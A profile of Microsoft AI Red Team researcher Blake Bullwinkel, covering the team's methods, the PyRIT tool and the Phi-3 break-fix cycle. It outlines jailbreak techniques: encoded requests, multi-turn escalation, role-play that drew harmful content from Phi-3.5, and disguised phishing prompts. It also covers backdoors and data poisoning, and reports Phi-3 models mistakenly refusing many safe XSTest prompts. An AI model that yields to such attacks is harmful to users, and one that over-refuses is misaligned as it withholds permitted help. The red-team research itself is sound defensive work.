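# Blake Bullwinkel's Career Path to the Microsoft AI Red Team

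## Who is Blake Bullwinkel, and what does the Microsoft AI Red Team do?

Blake Bullwinkel is a researcher on the Microsoft AI Red Team, a group that attacks Microsoft's own AI models and products to find out how they fail before customers do. He works on the safety and security of generative AI, especially language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and underlie chatbots, copilots and coding agents. He is the first author of the team's January 2025 paper on what it learned from testing more than 100 generative AI products. He is also an author of three machine learning papers from Harvard in 2022.

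His author page on Microsoft's security blog, *Blake Bullwinkel posts*, describes him as a researcher who studies safety and security vulnerabilities in generative AI systems. He works on "understanding and stress-testing model behavior under adversarial conditions" to reduce near-term risks and to inform the design of more robust systems in the long term. A biography that TechBuzz News (2025) printed after he lectured at Utah Valley University in February 2025 gives the same two aims, saying that he "develops attacks" on generative AI systems and hopes that studying the failures will show how to build more robust ones. The two texts are weak evidence of a shift from attacking models to understanding them, because the author page is undated and the wording is close enough that both probably draw on the same short biography.

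### What AI red teaming is

Ray's July 2024 Microsoft feature, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, traces the term "red teaming" to the Cold War, when the US Defense Department ran simulations in which red teams played the Soviets and blue teams played the United States and its allies. Cybersecurity adopted the terms a few decades later. A company's red team breaks into the company's own systems, using a real intruder's methods, so that the weaknesses it finds can be fixed.

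In Microsoft's *Enhancing AI safety* (2025), a post for business readers under his sole byline, Bullwinkel describes AI red teaming as probing AI systems for security vulnerabilities and for safety risks that could harm users. An ordinary red team tests whether an intruder can steal data or take over a machine. An AI red team also looks for safety risks such as stereotyped images, bad medical advice or instructions for making a toxin, all of which a system can produce without anyone breaking into it.

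In a 2023 post on its methods, Microsoft noted that security red teams mostly play malicious adversaries, while AI red teamers also play regular users who run into harmful output by accident. In CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded and leads the team, describes one of its recurring personas as "a teenager with a potty mouth".

Testing is also harder because a generative model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Conventional software generally does the same thing when given the same input, so an exploit either works or it doesn't. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told CSO Online that an attack on a generative model might work once in 100 attempts, or ten times, or ninety. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, a tester who makes 100 tries still has a 37% chance of never seeing it succeed,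 and needs about 300 tries to reduce that chance to 5%. Microsoft has responded by running several rounds of attacks within one operation and automating part of the work. The team's main tool for this is PyRIT (the Python Risk Identification Tool), open-source software from 2024 that sends attacks to an AI system and evaluates the replies.

In his post, Bullwinkel distinguishes red teaming from running a safety benchmark, although both can involve sending many prompts and scoring the replies. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of marking the answers, so it is good for comparing models but can only measure harms its makers had in mind. A red team can investigate harms that nobody has listed yet. For example, Bullwinkel describes testing whether a state-of-the-art language model could automate scams and persuade people to take risks. He adds that red teamers probe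 the whole product, including whatever surrounds the model.

Microsoft red teamed both the model and the product for Bing Chat, the chatbot it added to its search engine in 2023 using OpenAI's GPT-4. Its responsible AI experts first tested GPT-4 by itself, which showed early on what the model could do and how people might misuse it. Then dozens of security and responsible AI specialists from across the company spent hundreds of hours on the product, with the entire search experience in scope. Tests of GPT-4 alone could not have shown whether the safeguards specific to Bing Chat would work. Sherrets compares the model to a car's engine and wants people to "red team the entire car".

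### How the team began and what it covers

Siva Kumar formed the team in 2018. CSO Online dates the launch to 2019, but Microsoft's own posts and Siva Kumar's April 2025 column in SC Media, *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, give 2018. The team began as a fairly conventional group of security experts who targeted machine learning systems. Then it got access to GPT-4, before the public release of ChatGPT in 2022. He wrote that the tools, procedures and catalogue of failures it had built up were no longer useful, and that "in essence, we had to start all over again."

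The team's current range of work comes from a merger of two groups. Siva Kumar's group looked for security weaknesses, while Forough Poursabzi led researchers from around Microsoft who studied whether generative AI could do harm in other ways, through deliberate misuse or through flaws that training and evaluation had missed. Ray reports that the groups decided they would be stronger together. The joint team took on a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others, and its members speak 17 languages. Siva Kumar favors combining the two kinds of work because, he says, somebody should look at all of a system's risks in one place before a customer gets it. He concedes that the industry knows how to handle a security failure better than, say, a chatbot that makes a distressed user feel worse.

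When Microsoft announced the "Lessons" paper in January 2025, it said the team had conducted more than 80 operations covering more than 100 generative AI products as of October 2024. Siva Kumar wrote in his column that his team had tested every flagship model on Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. He said it had also tested every flagship Copilot, as Microsoft calls its AI assistants, and every release of Phi, Microsoft's family of small language models.

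### What happens to a finding

When Microsoft's red team gets a chatbot to produce something dangerous, it shows that this can happen. Other people assess how often it happens and how much it matters. According to Ray, the red team sends each issue to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which evaluates how much of a threat it poses, and other groups then deal with it. Microsoft calls these three steps mapping, measuring and managing risk. The names match three of the four functions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework; the fourth is "govern".

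A single fix is rarely enough to manage a risk. Developers can add classifiers that flag harmful content, rewrite the model's standing instructions, or limit how far a conversation drifts from its topic. They can also change the model itself through post-training, which follows the initial learning from text and is meant to make the model useful and safe. The red team's findings shaped both the measurements and the safeguards for Bing Chat before it shipped.

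The red team then attacks again. Microsoft calls these repeated rounds a break-fix cycle, a term from a 2024 paper on the post-training of its Phi-3 models. It does not expect the rounds to produce an unbreakable system, but aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain.

Ray describes the AI Red Team as separate from the people who build the technology. While describing the team in a 2023 post, Microsoft repeated its promise that all high-risk AI systems will go through independent red teaming before deployment. In that context, "independent" seems to mean independent of the product's developers. Testers and developers still work for the same company, and outsiders learn about the results largely from what that company publishes.

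### The team in 2026

The team has become much busier since the "Lessons" paper. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 100 operations in 2025 alone, and testing at 1.5 times the previous year's level. If that ratio refers to operations, the team ran about 70 in 2024, which would mean most of the 80-odd operations it had counted by October 2024 were recent.

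The red team tests only a fraction of what Microsoft releases. The company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, while the team runs about 100 operations a year. The two figures cover slightly different periods, and one operation can include several products, but the team still cannot cover them all. Microsoft reserves it for "novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios." Product groups assess their own releases, and central teams run further measurements on the riskier ones.

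The team's targets have changed too. In *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios*, Briefly's extract from a March 2026 magazine article, Tori Westerhoff, a principal AI security researcher on the team, says the work ranges from single product features to frontier models, the most capable ones available. The risks now include loss of control, where an AI system is no longer under human direction, and memory attacks, where someone manipulates a system into storing false information.

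Another line of work concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor. The danger is greatest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and whose users may know little about how they were made. Microsoft's *Giorgio Severi posts*, the author page of Bullwinkel's colleague, lists a post on a scanner for finding backdoored language models at scale.

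The AI Red Team remains organisationally separate from Microsoft's cybersecurity red team. Pete Bryan, the AI Red Team's technical lead, told CSO Online that the two teams work together increasingly closely because of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks as well as producing text. An agent has the weaknesses of both conventional software and a language model, and neither team can deal with the combination alone.

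In July 2026 the team also launched the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which Siva Kumar announced in Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. EXTRA provides unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents for research on AI safety and security. It also includes a network of outside specialists who can join operations that need a language, regional background or technical field the team lacks. Siva Kumar reasons that no single internal team can replicate that range of expertise. Bullwinkel and 15 others are thanked by name in the post for their work on the project.

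Microsoft gives no headcount in any of these accounts. The "Lessons" paper has 26 authors, but they include senior executives such as Mark Russinovich, and some team members may not be listed. Siva Kumar writes in the column that 95% of the team speaks more than one language, which, taken literally, requires at least 20 people. A team of a few dozen would fit both figures.

### The evidence about Bullwinkel himself

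The best source for Bullwinkel's current job is his Microsoft author page, since an employer knows who works for it. The page lists no dates, education or earlier jobs, so it doesn't show when he joined or what he did before.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) lists Microsoft as their affiliation, which places Bullwinkel at the company by January 2025. His byline on the *Enhancing AI safety* post is from the same week. His latest byline is on *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November 12, 2026 post about how attackers can hijack coding agents by tampering with their post-training. That byline lists Microsoft Security Research, the Microsoft AI Red Team and five people, but does not show who belongs to which group. It therefore does not prove on its own that Bullwinkel was still on the red team that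 month, but together with the author page it is good evidence that he was.

Bullwinkel worked as a data scientist before he joined the team, according to his biography on TechBuzz News, a secondary source. The Microsoft page does not include this detail, and the biography does not list his employer.

The link to Harvard is weaker. Neither biography mentions the university, so the connection rests mainly on dblp's *Blake Bullwinkel*, an entry in an index of computer science publications. The entry lists the three papers from 2022 and three from 2024 under one name. Two of the 2024 papers, on Phi-3 and PyRIT, come from the Microsoft team's work. The third is about using language models in humanitarian negotiations. An index like this can merge two people who share a name, and the entry shows no affiliation or homepage that would rule that out. The co-authors don't help confirm the link either,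 because nobody except Bullwinkel appears on both the 2022 and 2024 papers.

They are still very likely the same person. The name is unusual, the field is the same, and the dates fit together. Working as a data scientist is also a natural step between machine learning research at a university and a research job at Microsoft. But this is an inference from an index and a name, and confirming it would require a CV or a profile of his own that lists both Harvard and Microsoft.

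## What did he study and research before joining the team?

Bullwinkel was doing machine learning research at Harvard in 2022, but his degree and undergraduate college are undocumented. *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) and *DEQGAN* (Bullwinkel, Randle and colleagues, 2022), both of which he wrote as first author, list his affiliation as Harvard's Institute for Applied Computational Science (IACS) and give his Harvard email address for correspondence. Neither paper names a degree programme, and the affiliation would fit either a student or a member of the research staff. His Microsoft author page and TechBuzz News biography don't name his degree or undergraduate college either.

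Both papers appeared at workshops of the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Neither is about language models or about attacking AI systems.

### Private synthetic data and fairness

The fairness paper, from May 2022, concerns a problem for hospitals and others that hold sensitive records and want to let other people analyse them. One option is to release synthetic data, which are artificial records generated by a model that has learned the statistical patterns of the real ones. The model can still leak details about the people in the real records, but differential privacy limits that leakage.

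Take a randomised procedure f and two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small extra allowance. If δ is zero and ε is 1, one person's record can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times, a much weaker guarantee. The guarantee also covers anything analysts later compute from the output alone, so they can use a private synthetic data set as often as they like.

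The noise that protects individuals also makes the data less accurate, and earlier research had found that classifiers trained with differential privacy lose more accuracy on minority groups. Bullwinkel and colleagues investigated whether synthetic data cause a similar problem. Their measure of fairness was equalized odds. If A is a person's group, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the classifier's prediction, equalized odds requires

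Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y], for y = 0 and y = 1

In COMPAS, one of the paper's data sets, the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Equalized odds means that Black and white defendants who will not reoffend are equally likely to be wrongly predicted to do so, and that those who will reoffend are equally likely to be correctly predicted to do so. The paper measures unfairness by the gaps between the groups' rates. It also reports the F1-score, a measure of accuracy, because a classifier that always predicts "no" has no gap but is useless.

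The experiment covered four synthesizers, the programs that generate the private data. MWEM, an early method used as the baseline, adjusts an approximate distribution until it matches the real data on selected queries. DP-CTGAN and PATE-CTGAN are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. MST measures selected low-dimensional summaries of the data, adds noise, and builds a distribution that fits them.

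Besides COMPAS, the team used two data sets for predicting income, Adult and ACS Income. The protected attribute was race in COMPAS and gender in the other two. For each combination of synthesizer and data set, they generated 80 synthetic data sets, ten at each whole-number budget from 1 to 8. They trained a logistic regression classifier on each synthetic data set and tested it on real records they had held back.

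Three of the four synthesizers often made the classifiers less fair. On ACS Income, the average gaps were nearly twice those of a classifier trained on real data. The fourth synthesizer, MST, did not have this problem, and its F1-scores were close to those from real data. The other three were much less accurate. The privacy budget made little difference, because results varied more between trials at the same budget than between budgets.

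This is probably because the three synthesizers tended to shrink the smallest group in the data. A classifier trained on fewer examples of a group makes more mistakes about it. Fairness usually got worse where the group's share fell, as on ACS Income. MST kept the shares almost unchanged.

However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the synthesizer from the effect of QUAIL, a method that adds a private classifier to a synthesizer to make its data more useful for a known task. The team used QUAIL with the three synthesizers that performed poorly, MWEM and both GANs, but not with MST, which performed well.

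### The undersampling remedy

As a remedy, Bullwinkel and his co-authors balance the real data before it goes into the synthesizer, using a method they call multi-label undersampling. It sorts people into four groups by protected attribute and outcome, then randomly discards records from the larger groups until all four are the size of the smallest. The counts below are invented to show how it works.

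| Group | Invented count before | Count after |
|---|---|---|
| Men, high income | 3,000 | 500 |
| Men, low income | 4,000 | 500 |
| Women, high income | 500 | 500 |
| Women, low income | 2,500 | 500 |

Before balancing, high-income women make up 5% of the data, and 43% of men have a high income compared with 17% of women. Afterwards, high-income women make up 25%, and half of each sex has a high income. A synthesizer trained on the balanced data therefore has no link between sex and income to reproduce or exaggerate. In this example, balancing removes 8,000 of the 10,000 records.

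In the real experiments, undersampling produced more balanced synthetic data and smaller gaps between groups, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is better evidence for the explanation than the correlation alone, because the team changed the group shares and fairness changed too. It isn't conclusive, because undersampling also changes the amount of data and the overall rate of positive outcomes.

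The remedy may also weaken the privacy guarantee. Removing one high-income woman from the invented data reduces her group to 499, so the other three groups must shrink to match. Her record therefore affects four rows of the synthesizer's input. By the usual rule for groups of records, her guarantee could weaken from ε to as much as 4ε. At a privacy budget of ε = 1, the limit on how much her record can change the odds of an output would rise from a factor of 2.7 to about 55. The paper does not adjust its budgets for this.

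*Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) supports the concern. Rosenblatt and colleagues note that random undersampling can strengthen privacy, but undersampling that depends on the data can weaken it. The 2022 remedy depends on the data, because the size of the smallest group determines how many records to keep from the others. They also prove that oversampling weakens the privacy guarantee, because giving each minority record k extra copies multiplies ε by k + 1.

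The most direct follow-up is *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, July 2026), a benchmark that cites the fairness paper as earlier evidence that most synthesizers reduce fairness and that MST does better than the GANs. It describes such earlier studies as largely observational, although the fairness paper did test a remedy. The benchmark covers eight standard fairness methods, three kinds of classifier and privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20, mainly with a newer synthesizer called AIM.

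Angelozzi and Arcolezi found the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy by adjusting a classifier's predictions after training. The better of two such methods beat the best method that altered the training data in about 73% of paired comparisons. But the data-altering methods changed the synthetic records, whereas the 2022 remedy changes the real records before synthesis. Angelozzi and Arcolezi did not test that remedy, so their results don't show whether it works.

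They do give a reason to be more cautious about MST, which the 2022 paper suggested might be the better choice for real applications. When they applied fairness methods to classifiers trained on MST data, the classifiers remained much less accurate than equivalent ones trained on real data, even with generous privacy budgets. The two studies prepared their data differently and used different sets of classifiers, which may account for some of the disagreement.

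### The collaboration with Joshua Allen

Bullwinkel's earliest documented link to Microsoft is the fairness paper, which he co-wrote with Joshua Allen of Microsoft. The other four co-authors, Kristen Grabarz, Lily Ke, Scarlett Gong and Chris Tanner, share Bullwinkel's affiliation with Harvard's IACS.

Microsoft and Harvard were already working together on differential privacy, and the team ran its QUAIL synthesizers with SmartNoise, an open-source toolkit the two had developed jointly. QUAIL came from a Microsoft group working with the company's Responsible AI team, according to *Differential Privacy (Part 2)*, a post on the group's blog. Allen co-authored both the 2020 paper that proposed QUAIL and the team's study, in which every synthesizer that used QUAIL did worse than the one that didn't. This is some reassurance that the team wasn't promoting Microsoft's tools.

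The record doesn't show what Allen and Bullwinkel each contributed, or whether the project had anything to do with Bullwinkel's later job.

### DEQGAN: learning how to score a solution

DEQGAN, short for Differential Equation GAN, is a method for solving differential equations with neural networks. The September 2022 paper on it lists Bullwinkel and Dylan Randle as equal contributors, with Pavlos Protopapas and David Sondak as co-authors. All four list IACS as an affiliation, while Randle also lists Amazon Robotics and Sondak the software company Dassault Systèmes Simulia. The "adversarial" in GAN (generative adversarial network) refers to two networks training against each other, not to attacks on an AI system.

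The simplest equation in the paper is x′ + x = 0 with x(0) = 1. It describes a quantity that shrinks at a rate equal to its current size, and the exact solution is x(t) = e^(−t). To solve it with a neural network N, the method first builds a guess that must start in the right place:

x̃(t) = 1 + (1 − e^(−t)) × N(t)

At t = 0 the bracket is zero, so the guess equals 1 whatever the network outputs. Substituting the guess into the equation gives the residual, r(t) = x̃′(t) + x̃(t), which is zero wherever the guess satisfies the equation. If the network outputs −0.9 at every t, the residual is 0.1 everywhere. If it outputs −1, the residual is zero and the guess is exactly e^(−t).

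Networks trained this way are called physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs. They normally use a fixed formula, the loss function, to turn the residuals into a score that training is meant to lower. For a residual of 0.1, a squared loss gives 0.01 and an absolute loss gives 0.1. The Huber loss behaves like the squared loss for small errors and like the absolute loss for large ones. Statisticians have good reason to use squared errors when data contain Gaussian noise, but an equation like x′ + x = 0 has no noise. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore argue that theory gives no reason to prefer one loss over another.

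Their alternative is to train a second network, the discriminator D, to do the scoring. D receives a number and estimates the probability that it is "real". The real examples are zeros, from the right-hand side of the equation, and the fakes are the solver's residuals. D trains to increase

log D(0) + log(1 − D(r))

averaged over many values of t, while the solver trains to decrease log(1 − D(r)). Suppose the residual is 0.1 and D has learned to rate 0 as probably real and 0.1 as probably fake. The solver can then improve its score by moving N towards −1, which brings the residual closer to zero. D retrains on the smaller residuals, and the process repeats. Once every residual is zero, D can only guess.

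This may help because a fixed squared loss barely penalises small errors. A residual of 0.001 adds only 0.000001 to the loss, but a discriminator can keep adapting to ever smaller differences. This is only an intuition, and the paper does not establish what the discriminator learns.

### How accurate DEQGAN was

The researchers tested DEQGAN on twelve equations. The table gives the mean squared error (the average squared difference from the reference solution) for six of them. "Best fixed loss" is the lowest error achieved with squared, absolute or Huber loss.

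| Equation | Best fixed loss | Best fixed loss, retuned | DEQGAN | Standard numerical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay, x′ + x = 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Heat | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Burgers' (a steepening wave) | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| SIR (an epidemic) | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Modified Einstein gravity | 1 × 10⁻² | 1 × 10⁻² | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
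| Allen–Cahn (a reaction that spreads) | 4 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

In the main results, DEQGAN had a lower error than all three fixed losses on all twelve equations. But the team had tuned the training settings for DEQGAN and used the same settings for the other methods. They also reported the best of ten runs for each method, which is weak evidence of how a typical run performs.

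DEQGAN's advantage is real but smaller than the main results suggest. An appendix reports results after tuning the fixed losses separately. The paper says this tuning made no significant difference, but it cut the lowest fixed-loss error on exponential decay by a factor of 500. DEQGAN still had the lowest error on ten of the twelve equations. It tied on SIR, and the Huber loss did better on Allen–Cahn because the appendix gives DEQGAN's error there as 5 × 10⁻³.

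Standard numerical methods beat DEQGAN on five of the twelve equations, even though the team gave them only as many grid points as the neural networks used. For exponential decay, the standard method was fourth-order Runge–Kutta. Doubling its grid points should cut its squared error by a factor of about 256, enough to overtake DEQGAN with very little extra computation. The DEQGAN experiments and tuning took 13,272 hours of processor time in total. For these equations, DEQGAN is better understood as an improvement to PINNs than as a replacement for standard methods, which also provide error bounds that PINNs lack.

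### How reliably it trained

GANs are often unstable in training, and DEQGAN has a particular difficulty because all its "real" examples are exactly zero. Many different discriminators can separate zero from everything else, and they may push the solver in very different directions. To counter this, DEQGAN adds random noise to both the zeros and the residuals so that they overlap, and reduces the noise as the two networks come into balance. It also monitors the residuals during the first quarter of training and stops any run in which they vary too much.

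The team tested both measures in 500 runs on x′ + x = 0, with randomly chosen starting weights and learning rates. They counted a run as poor if its final error was 10⁻⁵ or more. Without either measure, 12.4% of runs were poor. Noise alone reduced this to 8.0%, stopping bad runs early to 0.4%, and both together to zero.

Most of that improvement came from discarding failed runs. Early stopping doesn't repair a run, so the user has to start again with different settings. It would have stopped only 4% of the runs with errors of 10⁻⁸ or less. But the test covered only the easiest equation in the paper, so it is weak evidence of how often DEQGAN would fail on a harder one, such as the gravity system.

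Ciftci and Hackl (2023) mention DEQGAN as related work in *A physics-informed GAN Framework based on Model-free Data-Driven Computational Mechanics* but don't test it. In *Gen-PINNs*, Akmal, Sepehrnoori and Pyrcz (2026) train discriminators to compare residuals with zero, as DEQGAN does, and report better accuracy than standard PINNs on equations including Burgers' and Allen–Cahn. The similarity alone doesn't show that they built on DEQGAN. They describe the use of GANs for this kind of problem as still limited, so the approach had not become standard by 2026.

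*When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs* (2026) examines DEQGAN most closely, rerunning it with different balances of training between its two networks. Adversarial training helped only when the discriminator's signal pushed the solver in a direction that also reduced the residuals. When the discriminator received 1,000 updates for each solver update, it became too strong, and after roughly 200 steps many residuals gave the solver almost no training signal.

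## When did he join the team, and with whom has he worked?

Bullwinkel probably joined Microsoft between November 2022 and May 2024, and he was on its AI Red Team by July 2024. No public source gives a start date, so these dates come from the affiliations listed on his papers.

His last paper with only a Harvard affiliation is *Transfer Learning with Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Efficient Simulation of Branched Flows* (Pellegrin, Mattheakis and colleagues, November 2022). It tests DEQGAN, among other methods, on a system of equations for particles moving through a random landscape. dblp lists nothing under his name for the next 18 months.

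The next paper, from May 2024, is *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2024). It lists him at both Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences and Microsoft in Redmond. He is the only one of its 15 authors at Microsoft. This dual listing is the best evidence that the Harvard and Microsoft researchers are the same person. He may not still have been at Harvard in 2024, since researchers sometimes list the place where they began a project.

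The earliest evidence that he was on the red team is *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024), a July 2024 paper that describes how Microsoft made its Phi-3 language models safer. A version revised that August lists him first under the heading "AI Red Team". The July author list in dblp has the same 17 red team names in the same order, so he was probably under that heading from the start. Microsoft began releasing the Phi-3 models in April, so if he helped test them before release, he was on the team by that spring.

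He probably held the data scientist job mentioned in his TechBuzz News biography during the 18-month gap. The employer could have been Microsoft, which would mean he joined the company before the team, but no source mentions an earlier role there. His 2022 paper with Joshua Allen of Microsoft isn't evidence of how he was hired.

The negotiation study was a Harvard project, not red team work. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in planning templates that humanitarian negotiators use in conflict zones, then interviewed 13 experienced negotiators. On one case, GPT-4's answers had an average similarity to practitioners' answers of 0.92 to 0.93, where 1 means the same. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the measure mostly captures whether two texts cover the same subject, so a summary that swapped the two sides' demands could still score highly. The negotiators worried about confidentiality,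 Western bias and relying too much on the tool.

### Breaking and fixing Phi-3

The smallest Phi-3 model can run on a phone. Haider and colleagues made the family safer through a break-fix cycle with five stages:

1. Developers collect training examples about safety. Some come from public datasets, with answers that GPT-4 has rewritten, and others target problems the red team has reported.
2. They train the model on these examples mixed with ordinary ones. Part of the training teaches it to imitate good answers, and part teaches it to prefer the better of two answers.
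3. They run benchmarks for safety and general quality, and often return to stage 2 several times before choosing a version to hand over.
4. The AI Red Team attacks that version.
5. The benchmark results and the red team's findings show which weaknesses the next round of training should address.

The red team tested for harms that the training data did not necessarily cover, so it could find problems the developers had not prepared for. It tested the models in English, posing as two kinds of attacker and using single prompts and longer conversations.

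| Attacker | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled: a typical user who asks for harmful content directly | Plain requests | A bot running on GPT-4 keeps asking, for five or eight turns |
| Intermediate: someone who tries to get around the safeguards | Encoded requests and well-known jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) | Testers first get the model to answer "yes" repeatedly, or start with harmless questions and escalate |

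After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to a set of the red team's prompts. This large improvement reflects all of the safety training, so it doesn't show how much the red team added. Haider and colleagues compared the models only before and after the full process, so the result also doesn't confirm their belief that several rounds work better than one. The prompts came from the same team whose reports had shaped the training data, so the models might improve less on attacks that nobody on the team had thought of.

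The safer models also refused many harmless requests. XSTest, a public benchmark, has 200 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and 250 safe ones that it should answer. Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the unsafe prompts and 31 of the safe ones, while Meta's Llama 3 refused 82% of the unsafe prompts and six of the safe ones. Haider and colleagues call Llama 3 slightly better, which understates a fivefold difference in mistaken refusals. Phi-3-small refused 97% of the unsafe prompts, but also 66 of the safe ones.

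In August 2024, Microsoft released the Phi-3.5 models, which were designed to work in more languages. Fluent speakers tested one of them by hand in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. It usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all four. The break-fix cycle had made these easy attacks harder, but when testers drew the model into role-play over several turns, it still produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language.

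### What PyRIT does

The red team ran much of the Phi-3 testing through PyRIT. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe six components. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot will write a phishing email:

- **Datasets** supply the request, and perhaps a known jailbreak to wrap it in.
- **Converters** disguise it, for example by translating it, putting it into Morse code or turning it into an image.
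- **Targets** handle the connection to the chatbot and retry if the connection fails.
- **Scorers** judge the reply, often by asking another language model whether the attack worked.
- **Memory** stores the reply with both the original and the disguised request.
- **Orchestrators** run the whole sequence. In a longer conversation, they can have an attacking model write each new message in light of the last reply.

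PyRIT mostly saves repetitive work. Testing 200 requests, each disguised in ten ways, means preparing, sending and judging 2,000 prompts, which is tedious by hand but easy to automate. In the Phi-3 operation, the team used PyRIT to test more than 1,000 prompts across 15 categories of harm. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report that this took much less time than manual testing would have, but they don't give a measured comparison. The operation still took six weeks. People prepared the datasets, carried out the subtler multi-turn attacks themselves and checked the automated scores.

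They had good reason to check, because the scorer made mistakes in a separate demonstration. The team used PyRIT against Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. An attacking bot running on GPT-4o beat the first four of ten levels. In one conversation, the scorer counted the attack as a success when Gandalf had only listed the different letters in the password "POTENTIAL". In another, it accepted "WAVELENGTH" with an E missing. A human could guess both words from those replies, so the errors matter little in a game, but similar errors in a safety test would distort the count of harmful answers.

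Lopez Munoz and colleagues write that the team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. Microsoft's own count that October was 80-odd operations on more than 100 products, so the higher figure may be a count of products.

By July 2024, PyRIT had about 1,500 stars on GitHub, and people had made 266 copies of its code to work on. Students and researchers at Stanford had helped add two published attack methods. This shows early interest from outside Microsoft, but the figures are too old to show how many people use PyRIT in 2026 or how well it works on newer models and agents.

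### The people he works with

By March 2026, dblp listed six papers that Bullwinkel had written with the Microsoft team. Three are the Phi-3, PyRIT and "Lessons" papers. The others are *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) and two papers with Bullwinkel as first author, one on multi-turn jailbreaks and one on backdoors. The table shows seven colleagues who co-wrote at least three of the six.

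| Colleague | Phi-3, 2024 | PyRIT, 2024 | "Lessons", 2025 | Jailbreaks, 2025 | Agents, 2025 | Backdoors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amanda Minnich | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ram Shankar Siva Kumar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Giorgio Severi | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yonatan Zunger | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gary Lopez | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
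| Martin Pouliot | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Keegan Hines | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Bullwinkel has only five co-authors on the backdoor paper: Minnich, Siva Kumar, Severi, Zunger and Hines. All five are also on the jailbreak paper. They look like his closest research collaborators, although he may work just as closely with people he hasn't published with.

The longer author lists tell us less about his role. The revised Phi-3 paper groups its 31 contributors by team, which shows that Bullwinkel was in the group that attacked the model, not the one that trained it. He is first in the red team group, which may mean that he led its part of the work, but the paper doesn't explain the order. He is eleventh of 20 authors on the PyRIT paper, which could mean that he wrote code, tested it in operations or helped with the text. Hines and Mark Russinovich also contributed to PyRIT,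 but they appear only in the acknowledgments. The "Lessons" paper is better evidence of a leading role, because he is first of its 26 authors and it gives only his and Siva Kumar's email addresses.

Minnich is the only person on all six papers, and she also co-wrote the November 2026 post about hijacking coding agents. She came to the team from security research. According to SC World's undated profile *Amanda Minnich*, she looked for foreign election interference, spam and other abuse at Twitter by finding clusters of connected accounts. She had also used machine learning to classify malware at Sandia National Laboratories and the security company Mandiant. She has a doctorate in computer science from the University of New Mexico.

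According to his Microsoft author page, Severi specialises in data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data to change its behaviour, and in the risks of giving AI systems long-term memory. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, so his expertise fits the 2026 paper, on which he is second author. The page doesn't cover his earlier career.

Russinovich co-wrote only two of the six papers, but his work is closely connected to Bullwinkel's. With Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan, he developed Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and escalates. The red team used similar attacks on Phi-3 in 2024. A year later, Russinovich and Salem joined Bullwinkel on the paper about why such multi-turn attacks work.

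Before joining the team, Pete Bryan, a co-author of the Phi-3, PyRIT and "Lessons" papers, led a group in Microsoft's Threat Intelligence Center that wrote detections for major attackers, according to his speaker biography for the security conference BruCON. The biography also describes him as the leader of the AI Red Team, but other sources give that role to Siva Kumar.

Siva Kumar worked on tools for attacking AI systems before PyRIT. He wrote about Counterfit, an open-source program for assessing the security of older kinds of machine learning. Lopez Munoz and colleagues list Counterfit among the tools that don't support attacks on generative models, which is one reason the team needed PyRIT.

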